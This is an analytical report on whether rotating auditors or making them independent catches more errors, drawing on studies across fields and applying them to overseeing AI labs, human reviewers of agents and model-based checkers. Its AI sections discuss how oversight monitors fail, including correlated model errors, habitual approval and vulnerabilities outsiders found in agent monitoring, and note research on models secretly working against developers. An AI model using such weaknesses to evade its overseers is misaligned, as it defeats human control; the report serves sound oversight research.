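A forced change of auditor can leave a company with very few candidates. Suppose a multinational thinks only the four largest firms can audit it. The current auditor has to leave. If another firm is running the company's new accounting system and can't audit its own work, only two are left, and one of those may already audit the company's main competitor. With so little choice, the company may have to accept a firm that knows its industry poorly. It also has less power to demand a better audit, since both candidates know it can't hire anyone else.

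### What a change has to achieve

The financial cost of changing firms is fairly modest. If a new firm works 17% more hours in the first year of a nine-year term, that adds about 2% to the term's total hours. Even the higher costs the GAO estimated would be small for a large company.

Weaker audits in the early years could do much more harm. Suppose that 1% of an established firm's audits go badly wrong, and that the rate is 2.8 times as high in each of a new firm's first three years, as the Italian suspensions imply if they accurately reflect bad work. Each change of firm would then add about 0.05 bad audits on average, or one for every 19 changes. The new firm's fresh attention or greater independence would have to prevent at least that many to offset the increase.

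If the true ratio is only 1.3, the extra harm falls to one additional bad audit for every 111 changes. A new auditor's mistakes could also be small and soon corrected, while an error that has grown for ten years could bring down the company. A lawmaker who cares mostly about rare disasters could therefore reasonably accept more first-year errors in exchange for fewer long-running ones. None of the studies of forced changes shows that rotating firms produces this trade-off.

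On current evidence, a new firm changes what auditors examine and report more than a new partner does, but it has no proven advantage in the accuracy of the accounts. This evidence does not justify changing firms frequently. The case against a limit of ten years or more is weaker, because the extra work and early mistakes that come with a new firm would occur less often.

In August 2026 the Australian Institute of Company Directors responded to a Treasury options paper in *Regulation of accounting, auditing and consulting firms in Australia* (2026). It opposed making companies change audit firms every 20 years, but supported requiring large ones to hold a tender every ten. Its members felt that a tender lets them compare their auditor's work and fees with rivals' and invites fresh perspectives.

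Directors have an interest in keeping their freedom to choose an auditor, but a tender does let a company hear other firms' ideas without losing its current auditor's knowledge. The other firms' view of the accounts will be shallow because they haven't audited them. A company could learn more by giving each bidder ten years of figures for its main estimates and asking which estimates the bidder would challenge.

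## Whether newness or independence does the work

When a company changes its audit firm, the people, their knowledge of the client and the fees at stake all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them explains whether the new firm finds more problems. Checking arrangements vary more in other fields, so researchers there can change one of these factors while the others stay roughly the same.

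If a new auditor catches drift mainly because they are new to the client, rotation is the right remedy, whoever pays the auditor. If independence from the client matters more, replacing one client-paid auditor with another will achieve little.

### New inspectors in Florida's restaurants

Florida's restaurant inspectors work for the state, so when a new one takes over, the employer stays the same. That makes restaurant inspection a good setting for studying newness.

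In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) attribute differences between one visit and the next to inspectors varying in how strict they are and which faults they care about, and to their paying more attention on a first visit than on later ones. After adjusting for the differences between inspectors, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector reports 13% to 18% more violations than an inspector returning for a second visit.

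A new inspector may find new faults because his priorities differ from his predecessor's, rather than because he is new. Suppose a kitchen has ten faults. One inspector always reports the six that concern food temperatures and hygiene, and the owner fixes them. A second inspector, who cares more about the building, then reports the other four. He is no more alert than the first, and he would have reported the same four if he had visited many times before. A regulator could get this benefit by alternating two experienced inspectors. The new concerns that Federsel found in European audit reports after a change of firm may partly reflect such differences in priorities.

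The adjusted figure is better evidence of fading attention than the penny-jar experiments were. It implies that someone making a second visit finds 12% to 15% less than a newcomer would. If auditors lost attention at that rate every year, the best term in the invented model of knowledge and noticing would be only two or three years.

That conclusion would be rash, though, because the drop after a first visit may happen only once, and an inspector's familiarity with a restaurant is probably less useful than an auditor's familiarity with a multinational's accounts. Gipper and colleagues found no comparable decline among American audit partners over five years.

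A loss of attention is the most likely explanation, but not the only one. A returning inspector may be reluctant to report an old fault because doing so would reveal that he missed it on his first visit, or because he has become friendly with the owner. The comparison therefore separates the effect of newness from that of pay, but it doesn't fully separate a loss of attention from a reluctance to speak. A count of violations also doesn't show whether each one was worth reporting, and some of the extra violations could be trivial ones that a more experienced inspector would rightly have ignored.

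### Factory auditors who had been there before

Clothing, toy and electronics brands often hire outside auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, could therefore measure both newness and payment in the same data, which covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009.

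They compared each factory with itself over time. Simplified, their equation looks like this:

log(expected violations) = factory's usual level + effect of the year + a × (a team member has audited here before) + b × (the factory or its agent pays) + effect of the audit's place in the sequence + other factors

An audit's place in the sequence matters because factories fix problems between audits. On average, auditors found 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, and a further 1.3 fewer in its third. Returning auditors can only appear from the second audit onwards, so without a term for the audit's place in the sequence, the equation would have attributed the effect of the factories' improvement to the returning auditors.

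| Difference between audits | Change in violations (average audit: 6.5) |
|---|---|
| A team member has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| The best-trained team member has taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team is all women instead of all men | 0.35 more |

The estimated effect of payment was about twice that of familiarity, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure which effect is larger. The true effect of familiarity could be close to zero or above 7%. If the two effects multiply, an audit affected by both would find about 12% fewer violations than an audit affected by neither.

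The familiarity effect is small compared with the others. A brand could expect to find about as many extra violations by sending someone with two more training courses as by sending a team that had never visited. But Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if even one member had visited before, so the 4% may understate the effect of replacing everyone.

The auditing company did not assign teams at random. Its managers said they chose people by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, and that the brands' decisions about who paid had nothing to do with a factory's record. Their account makes serious bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

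Short and colleagues acknowledge that the data also can't show why familiar auditors report less. The auditors may keep looking where they looked last time, or they may have become friendly with the managers or started taking bribes.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on independence is a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must have an outside audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year to measure the plant's air and water pollution and sends a report to the state regulator.

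The system already had strict rotation, since no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors for false reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how well this worked by sending independent engineers to repeat the measurements.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. For dust and soot from boilers, they reported that 93% of ordinary plants were within the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Of the auditors' dust and soot readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors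 probably never took the samples.

A three-year limit couldn't prevent lenient auditing, because a plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another. Auditors also had a reason to build a reputation for leniency, since it would attract their next client.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For roughly half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangements as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
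2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
3. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Pollution at these plants also fell, and about six months after the last audits it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the ordinary plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned the truth.

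Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading under the new system. The same firms reported more honestly when someone else chose, paid and checked them, so the result can't be due to better auditors joining the scheme.

Newness could still have contributed a little, because the researchers allocated auditors again at the start of the second year, whereas an ordinary plant could keep its auditor for up to three years. But an auditor who has stopped noticing things should report some readings too high and others too low, and these readings clustered just below the limit. That pattern suggests that auditors were making readings up, and bringing in a new auditor doesn't fix that.

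Reported pollution at the plants in the scheme fell during the first year, jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, and then fell again. Duflo and colleagues attribute the falls to cleaner plants and the jump to the new payments for accuracy. But the pattern could also have appeared if auditors' attention faded over time and recovered when they were reassigned. The payments seem the more likely cause of the jump, but because both changes came at the start of the second year, the timing doesn't show which was responsible.

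The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. They found tentative evidence that rechecks had some effect of their own, since auditors who had recently faced one became more accurate at ordinary plants too.

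In Gujarat, auditors at ordinary plants reported 17% of readings as above the limit, while auditors in the scheme reported 32%. That increase of almost 90% is several times the increase from a new inspector in Florida. But independence helps most where existing incentives are worst, and Gujarat's were close to the worst possible because audits cost less than the measurements. In the factory audits, where brands had their own reputations to protect, changing who paid made a difference of only about 8%.

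Company auditing probably resembles the factories more than Gujarat, because audit firms face lawsuits, inspections and public damage to their reputations. South Korea's designated auditors resemble the first of the four changes. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where learning a client's books takes a lot of work, so that auditors could be independent without giving up their knowledge of the client.

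### Loan officers who know they are leaving

Rotation may also work before the newcomer arrives. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized companies in Argentina. Each loan officer followed a group of borrowers and reported how likely they were to repay. The bank's policy was to move officers to other borrowers after three years.

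When officers expected to move soon, they reported more bad news about their borrowers, and their reports predicted repayment better. The greater accuracy shows that they were not just becoming gloomier to protect themselves. The bank's lending decisions also responded more to the officers' reports.

The researchers' explanation is that reporting a problem herself hurt an officer's career less than having her successor expose it. Fresh eyes can't account for the change, because no newcomer had looked at the loans yet. Some officers may have checked their files more carefully before handing them over, but many had probably known about the problems and kept quiet.

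This is the best support for Biggs's idea that an auditor tidies up when a successor is coming, and it fits the extra corrections that Lennox and colleagues found in Chinese partners' final year. But the prospect of exposure is probably weaker in company auditing. Both loan officers worked for a bank that would lose money on a bad loan, so their employer wanted the truth, which an audit firm's client often doesn't.

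With a fixed date, the pressure to be honest also comes mostly at the end of the term. An officer who learns of a problem in her first year could leave it unreported for almost two more years. The bank could draw rotation dates at random instead, which would spread the pressure over the whole term but make it weaker in any given month.

### When anaesthetists hand over

Newcomers can miss things because they don't know the case, and studies that count the faults they find can't measure this. Studies of surgery can measure the harm more directly, because researchers can see what happened to the patient. During a long operation, one anaesthetist sometimes hands over to another and leaves. The second has a record and a briefing, but hasn't watched how the patient responded to the drugs or to losing blood.

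*Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes* (Jones and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between 2009 and 2015. In 5,941 cases, the first anaesthetist handed the patient's care over completely to another. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the patients, a gap of 6.8 percentage points remained. If handovers caused all of that gap, about one handover in 15 would lead to an additional bad outcome.

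*Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care* (Meersch et al., 2022) tested this with a randomised trial at 12 German hospitals. The trial assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients, whose operations were due to last at least two hours, to either a handover or one anaesthetist throughout. A similar combination of death, readmission and complications affected 30% of the handover group and 33% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to 1.9 points more.

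In ordinary practice, an anaesthetist hands over when a shift ends before the operation does. Operations that go badly tend to run late, so trouble can cause the handover rather than result from it. The Ontario researchers' adjustments removed more than half of the original 15-point gap, but they could adjust only for what the records contained, which might not include a surgeon's unexpected difficulty halfway through. The German researchers assigned handovers at random, so difficult operations should have been about equally common in both groups.

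The trial makes harm on the scale of the Ontario estimate unlikely, at least for patients and hospitals like these. It doesn't show that handovers are harmless, because the range still includes an increase of 1.9 points, or one more bad outcome in every 53 handovers. The staff also knew they were in a trial and may have briefed each other more carefully than usual.

A null result here could hide two real effects that cancel out. The second anaesthetist may notice a problem that the first had got used to, but miss another because they didn't see the first few hours. A hospital deciding whether to allow handovers needs only the net effect, but that doesn't show whether fresh eyes work.

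The American studies that linked new auditors to worse accounts have the same weakness as the Ontario study, so the harm they suggest may also shrink under a fairer test. But the German result doesn't necessarily apply to auditing, because an anaesthetist can question a colleague in the operating room, while an audit firm that has just lost a client may not answer its successor's questions.

### Rotation and scepticism in the laboratory

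Even if newcomers look harder, the benefit may depend on their attitude. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) tested this in *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers on Audit Quality*. In their laboratory experiment, some participants played managers, who could report honestly or not, and others played auditors, who decided how thoroughly to check. Some auditors faced the same manager repeatedly, and others moved between managers.

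The experimenters also asked some auditors how likely the manager was to be honest, and others how likely the manager was to be dishonest. Either answer gives the same information, but the second question makes people more sceptical.

Rotation improved the audits of those who had judged managers' honesty and worsened the audits of those who had judged managers' dishonesty. One plausible explanation is that long contact entrenches a trusting auditor's trust but helps a suspicious auditor learn how a particular manager behaves, and that rotation interrupts both processes.

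This simple game has none of a real audit's files, colleagues or lawsuits, so the direction of the result matters more than its size. It is still a useful warning for regulators, who usually demand more scepticism and more rotation together, because the combination could achieve less than scepticism alone.

### Faults on the day and slow decline

The studies separate the possible mechanisms to different degrees.

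| Study | Mechanism it isolates best | Main result | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Lee | Newness under the same employer | 13–18% more violations | Attention and reluctance to correct oneself |
| Short and colleagues | Newness and payment, estimated separately | 4% fewer violations with a familiar auditor, 8% fewer if the factory side pays | The reasons for each effect |
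| Duflo and colleagues | Independence | About 80% fewer false reports | Assignment, pay and rechecks |
| Hertzberg and colleagues | Anticipation of a successor | More bad news and better accuracy | Honesty and a closer last look |
| Jones and colleagues | Lost familiarity, without randomisation | 6.8 points more bad outcomes | Handovers and difficult operations |
| Meersch and colleagues | Handovers, with randomisation | No significant difference | Lost familiarity and fresh attention |
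| Bowlin and colleagues | Newness under different attitudes | Helps trusting auditors, hurts sceptical ones | Learning and trust |

On this evidence, newness has a fairly small effect, and independence can have a much larger one where the checker's incentives are bad. Neither conclusion applies directly to gradual drift, because most of these studies measure faults that someone missed on one occasion.

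Anyone with the rulebook can see on the day of a visit that a blocked fire exit or a pollution reading above the legal limit breaks the rules. The rule serves as a fixed baseline, so a newcomer doesn't need to know the history. A slowly falling bad-debt allowance breaks no rule on any one day, so the Florida figure could overstate how much fresh eyes would help against drift.

It could also understate the effect. The previous watcher approved every step of a slow decline, so her judgement of that decline may be further off than her judgement of a blocked exit. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

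The loan officer study is the closest match to gradual drift, since borrowers often weaken over many months while the same officer keeps reporting on them. But the officers in that study speak up because a successor is coming, so we can't tell from it whether the successor would have spotted the decline unaided.

Researchers could sort the restaurant violations in existing inspection records into those that build up slowly, such as grease in a ventilation duct, and those that appear suddenly, such as a broken refrigerator. If new inspectors have a bigger advantage in finding the slow ones, that would be direct evidence that a fresh look helps catch drift.

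An experiment could vary both newness and who pays the auditor. Auditors would review a series of accounts in which one allowance falls slightly each year. Half would have approved the earlier years themselves, and half would be new. Within each half, the client would pay some auditors and a central fund would pay the rest. If 20% of the returning auditors and 35% of the new ones objected, about 270 auditors would be enough to detect the difference. The same sample would also be enough to detect a difference of that size between auditors paid by the client and those paid by the fund.

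## Changing and outside overseers for AI systems

Some overseers of AI assess the companies that build it, much as auditors assess a company's accounts. Others check individual answers and actions by AI systems, increasingly with other AI models. Nobody seems to have compared new and returning assessors at an AI company, so advice about assessing companies relies mostly on inference from auditing and inspection. The evidence about checking outputs is more direct.

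### Tenure in proposals for AI audits

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 13 existing audit schemes, covering subjects from children's toys to nursing homes, for lessons on auditing algorithms. Only two require auditors to rotate: the audit of listed companies' accounts and California's checks on greenhouse gas reports. In both, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The survey lists no rotation rule for the four schemes that regulators run themselves, perhaps because government inspectors don't depend on keeping clients.

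Raji and colleagues say there is strong evidence that familiarity makes auditors lenient, which seems overstated. One of their main examples is the study of factory audits, in which a familiar auditor reported only 4% fewer violations. Another is a study that found credit rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients, but this concerns contact rather than tenure.

They call the evidence on compulsory rotation mixed, because an auditor who leaves takes her expertise with her. A new auditor might need a long time just to understand, for instance, the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform. They would let an oversight board decide whether to require rotation. They argue much more firmly that companies shouldn't choose or pay their own auditors, and the Gujarat experiment supports making that the priority.

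In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) proposed a system in which outsiders would use confidential information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and keep audits separate from consulting. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would observe a cooling-off period.

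The plan doesn't list rotation among its main safeguards, and it favours long relationships between auditors and companies. It defines four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes between a few weeks and a few months, and the auditor accepts much of what the company says. At the third level, several auditors stay for years, monitor the company continuously and are paid by someone other than the company. The plan therefore relies on independence, not newness, to keep a long-serving auditor honest. Independence does less to help an auditor who has stopped noticing problems.

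Brundage and colleagues accept that some of these rules may have to be relaxed because there are so few experts. Someone who has recently left an AI company could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. Limits on income from a single client would also be hard to meet. In other fields, the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. An AI auditor with six equal clients and no other income would get about 17% from each.

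### Conclusions that expire

A financial audit covers a year that has already ended, but an AI company can change its system the day after an assessor approves it. Brundage and colleagues think an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state what each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and they want the conclusion to lapse when a material change undermines it. Auditors would examine governance and other things that change slowly once or twice a year, and review major releases and serious incidents as they happened. Software would monitor whatever changes fastest.

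This is a good plan for sudden changes. Whether it catches gradual drift depends on which changes count as material, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on that yet. If auditors compare each new version only with the one before it, a system could keep its certificate through a long decline made of small steps. They should compare each new version with the last one they examined in full.

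### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon promised the same. Details of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had just shaken the field. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

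These embedded evaluators are supposed to see what an outsider testing a finished model can't, such as how the company trained it and which warnings staff raised. But the pledges didn't specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or what they could publish.

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

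Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work itself, but had written in a blog post that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It gave no further comment to CNBC for *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron is a good reason to agree.

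The arrangement with METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, is better. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A newer partner, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

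Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared this arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Both kinds of reviewer work closely with the organization they examine, but a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank can't pick a different one, whereas Anthropic chose METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people can't audit a leading AI company.

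OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors and much shorter engagements:

| Assessor | Company | Reported size or length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
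| METR | OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | – | What happens inside models during training |

OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This access is valuable but well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

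The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

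### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. It told CNBC that they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle it.

The dismissals could weaken outside assessment whoever is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. Like a new auditor, a new assessor depends on staff to explain what is normal and where to look. An assessor with years of experience at the company could manage better without their help. OpenAI's programme combines short engagements with limited access to staff, so its assessors will arrive with fresh eyes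 but may struggle to learn what to examine.

### What governments could add

Some lawmakers want governments to license assessors. CNBC reported that California's governor signed two bills in September, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. In 2025, the nonprofit Fathom had proposed that governments license such organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, has a similar provision. In Europe, a voluntary code asks developers to get outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.

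Licensing lets a government remove bad assessors, but a company can still choose the most lenient of those who remain. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, yet plants there still found lenient ones. Licensing would work much better if the government or a central fund also assigned and paid the assessors, as in the Gujarat experiment.

Independent funding isn't enough on its own either. METR runs on donations, so it has no fee to lose, but it can't do this work without access to AI companies' models. Companies have given it that access and free use of the models. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their findings to keep a developer's goodwill. An assessor needs a right to return after an unfavorable report as much as it needs independent funding.

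### Too few assessors to rotate

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of leading AI systems. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Apollo had 15 to 20 in January, so a team of six would have taken up at least 30% of its staff. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each wanted six people from METR, they would need 36 of its staff.

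Finding qualified outside reviewers may be harder than funding them. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, several times its total contributions for 2024. But it takes time to train someone to find a flaw in an AI company's safety case, and the companies are hiring from the same small group of candidates.

Embedding evaluators in a company makes the choice between knowledge and a fresh view harder. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before embedding staff there, and has since published reviews of two sections of the August report. Reviewers who have read every report are well placed to spot an unannounced change between them, but as the years pass, they will increasingly be judging practices they have already accepted. Transluce will have only six weeks at OpenAI, which gives it little time to get used to the company's practices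 but also little time to learn about them.

How many extra people rotation needs depends on whether an assessor can go straight from one company to its rival. If she can, six companies could swap teams without anyone hiring. The companies are nervous about this, and Reuters reported that one idea under discussion was to bar evaluators from working at two labs at the same time. A compulsory gap between companies would be more expensive:

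people needed = places × (term + gap) / term

Suppose six companies each have six places for assessors, assessors must wait six months before moving to a rival, and each new assessor spends a month learning how the company works.

| Term | People needed for 36 places | Share of the term spent learning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 90 | 25% |
| 1 year | 54 | 8% |
| 3 years | 42 | 3% |

These figures are invented, but they show why short terms work badly in this field. Four-month terms would need more than twice as many people as three-year terms and would waste more of their time. People could do other useful work during the gap, but they couldn't fill any of the 36 places.

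Changing the whole organisation would be harder still, because assessors specialise. Apollo studies deception and SecureBio studies biological risks, so replacing one with the other would change which risk is assessed without bringing a fresh look at the original one.

### Terms, teams, assignment and second opinions

The best length for an assessor's term is unknown, and evidence from auditing may be a poor guide because AI systems change much faster than most businesses. Detailed knowledge of last year's model may soon be of little use, which would make losing an experienced assessor less harmful. But her knowledge of the staff, the monitoring tools and how decisions get made should last longer, and these are also the things she is most likely to become too comfortable with.

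Staggering overseers' terms keeps both new and experienced people on the team. An organisation with six overseers could replace two each year, so that everyone stays for three years and the team always has two people in their first year and two in their third. The studies of audits with two signing partners offer only partial support for this, and newcomers may defer to their colleagues. The organisation could ask newcomers to write down their own view of the main risks before hearing the team's.

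Having a third party assign assessors has the best evidence, since it was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. It doesn't directly help an assessor who has stopped noticing problems, but the third party could also limit how long she serves. Nobody has the authority to assign assessors to American AI companies, but the accord's signatories could agree to let an outside body assign at least one of their assessors without waiting for a law.

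A second assessor helps only if both examine the same thing independently. OpenAI has four assessors but has given each a different question, so they mostly can't catch each other's mistakes. OpenAI could ask one to repeat another's most important judgement without seeing the first answer. This would take fewer people than a second full assessment and would show how often qualified assessors disagree, which Brundage and colleagues also want to measure.

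There is some direct evidence that outsiders find problems at AI companies. One person from METR and one from the research group Redwood spent three weeks testing the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. They may have succeeded because they were new to the system, because they were skilled, or because they had three weeks to do nothing else. A comparison with equally skilled OpenAI staff given the same three weeks would have helped show whether being outsiders mattered.

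With so few assessors, the most sensible arrangement is probably to keep the same assessing organisation, replace its staff at staggered intervals, and get a separate second opinion on the few claims that matter most. This is an inference from other fields, and the arrangement would be worth changing if returning assessors at AI companies missed far more than new ones.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

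Many companies ask a person to approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user for permission before some actions, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. Users may be approving out of habit, or most of the requests may have been fine.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. The study doesn't show whether they caught as many mistakes this way, so it's unclear whether they had become complacent or just more efficient.

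Some reviewers defer to an AI system from the start. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
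| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The experiment was small and didn't follow anyone over months, but it gives companies a reason not to rotate reviewers by replacing tired ones with beginners, who are more likely to accept whatever the machine suggests. An experienced reviewer who is new to the case may still bring a fresh look.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This makes an AI system's errors harder to catch as it improves, because they become rarer. A new reviewer would see errors just as rarely and would probably soon miss just as many.

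A company could deal with this by planting known errors among the outputs, as airports do when they add fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. Planted errors make reviewers expect real ones more. They also give the company a fixed test of its reviewers. If someone caught 90 of 100 planted errors in January and 70 of 100 similar ones in June, her attention has probably faded and it's time to move her. Company auditing has no equivalent measure, which is why this report had to make up the rate at which auditors stop noticing problems earlier. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, though, or reviewers will learn to spot the plants instead.

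### Models that make the same mistakes

AI systems now produce more than people can read, so developers often use one model to check another. If the checker seems to be missing things, they might replace it with a model from a different company, but this works only if the new checker makes different mistakes from the old one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models made very similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

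In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. The researchers also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. Both studies used models that are now old, so the exact numbers may not apply to current ones, but that trend gives no reason to expect an improvement.

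A short calculation shows what similar errors do to a fresh look. Suppose the old and new checkers each miss a share m of errors, and the correlation between their misses is r. The new checker then catches this share of the errors that the old one missed:

share caught = (1 − m) × (1 − r)

If each model misses 20% of errors, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Old misses that the new model catches | Errors that both models miss |
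|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 17% |

The 60% in Kim and colleagues' study measures how often two models' wrong answers match, whereas r measures how often the two models go wrong together. To measure r, developers would have to run both models on cases from their own checking task where they already know the errors.

The table also shows that replacing the checker is the wrong remedy when the old and new models are equally good, because the new model will still miss 20% of errors, even if they are different ones. Using both models cuts the misses to 12% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A weaker model can be a better addition than an equally good one if its mistakes are different. If it misses 40% of errors but its misses are unrelated to the old model's, the two together miss only 8%.

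Auditors from different firms may also make correlated errors, since they learn the same standards and take similar exams. But this correlation is much harder to measure, because nobody can have two firms audit the same 1,000 companies with known errors.

### Checkers with no memory

A model that examines each case in a new session doesn't remember the cases it passed before, so familiarity with a supplier's excuses or embarrassment about last year's approval can't affect its judgment. It still keeps what it learned in training about accounting or software. This follows from how such systems work, but it doesn't show that they catch more drift than people do.

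The biases a model learned in training, such as overrating confident explanations, affect the first case as much as the ten-thousandth. But a steady bias interferes less with detecting drift than with detecting single errors. Bathroom scales that read two kilos too high will still show that someone has gained weight. A developer who has the same model score a sample of outputs every month, with the same instructions, can see whether the scores are falling even if they are all too high. This won't work if the decline is in something the model can't recognise.

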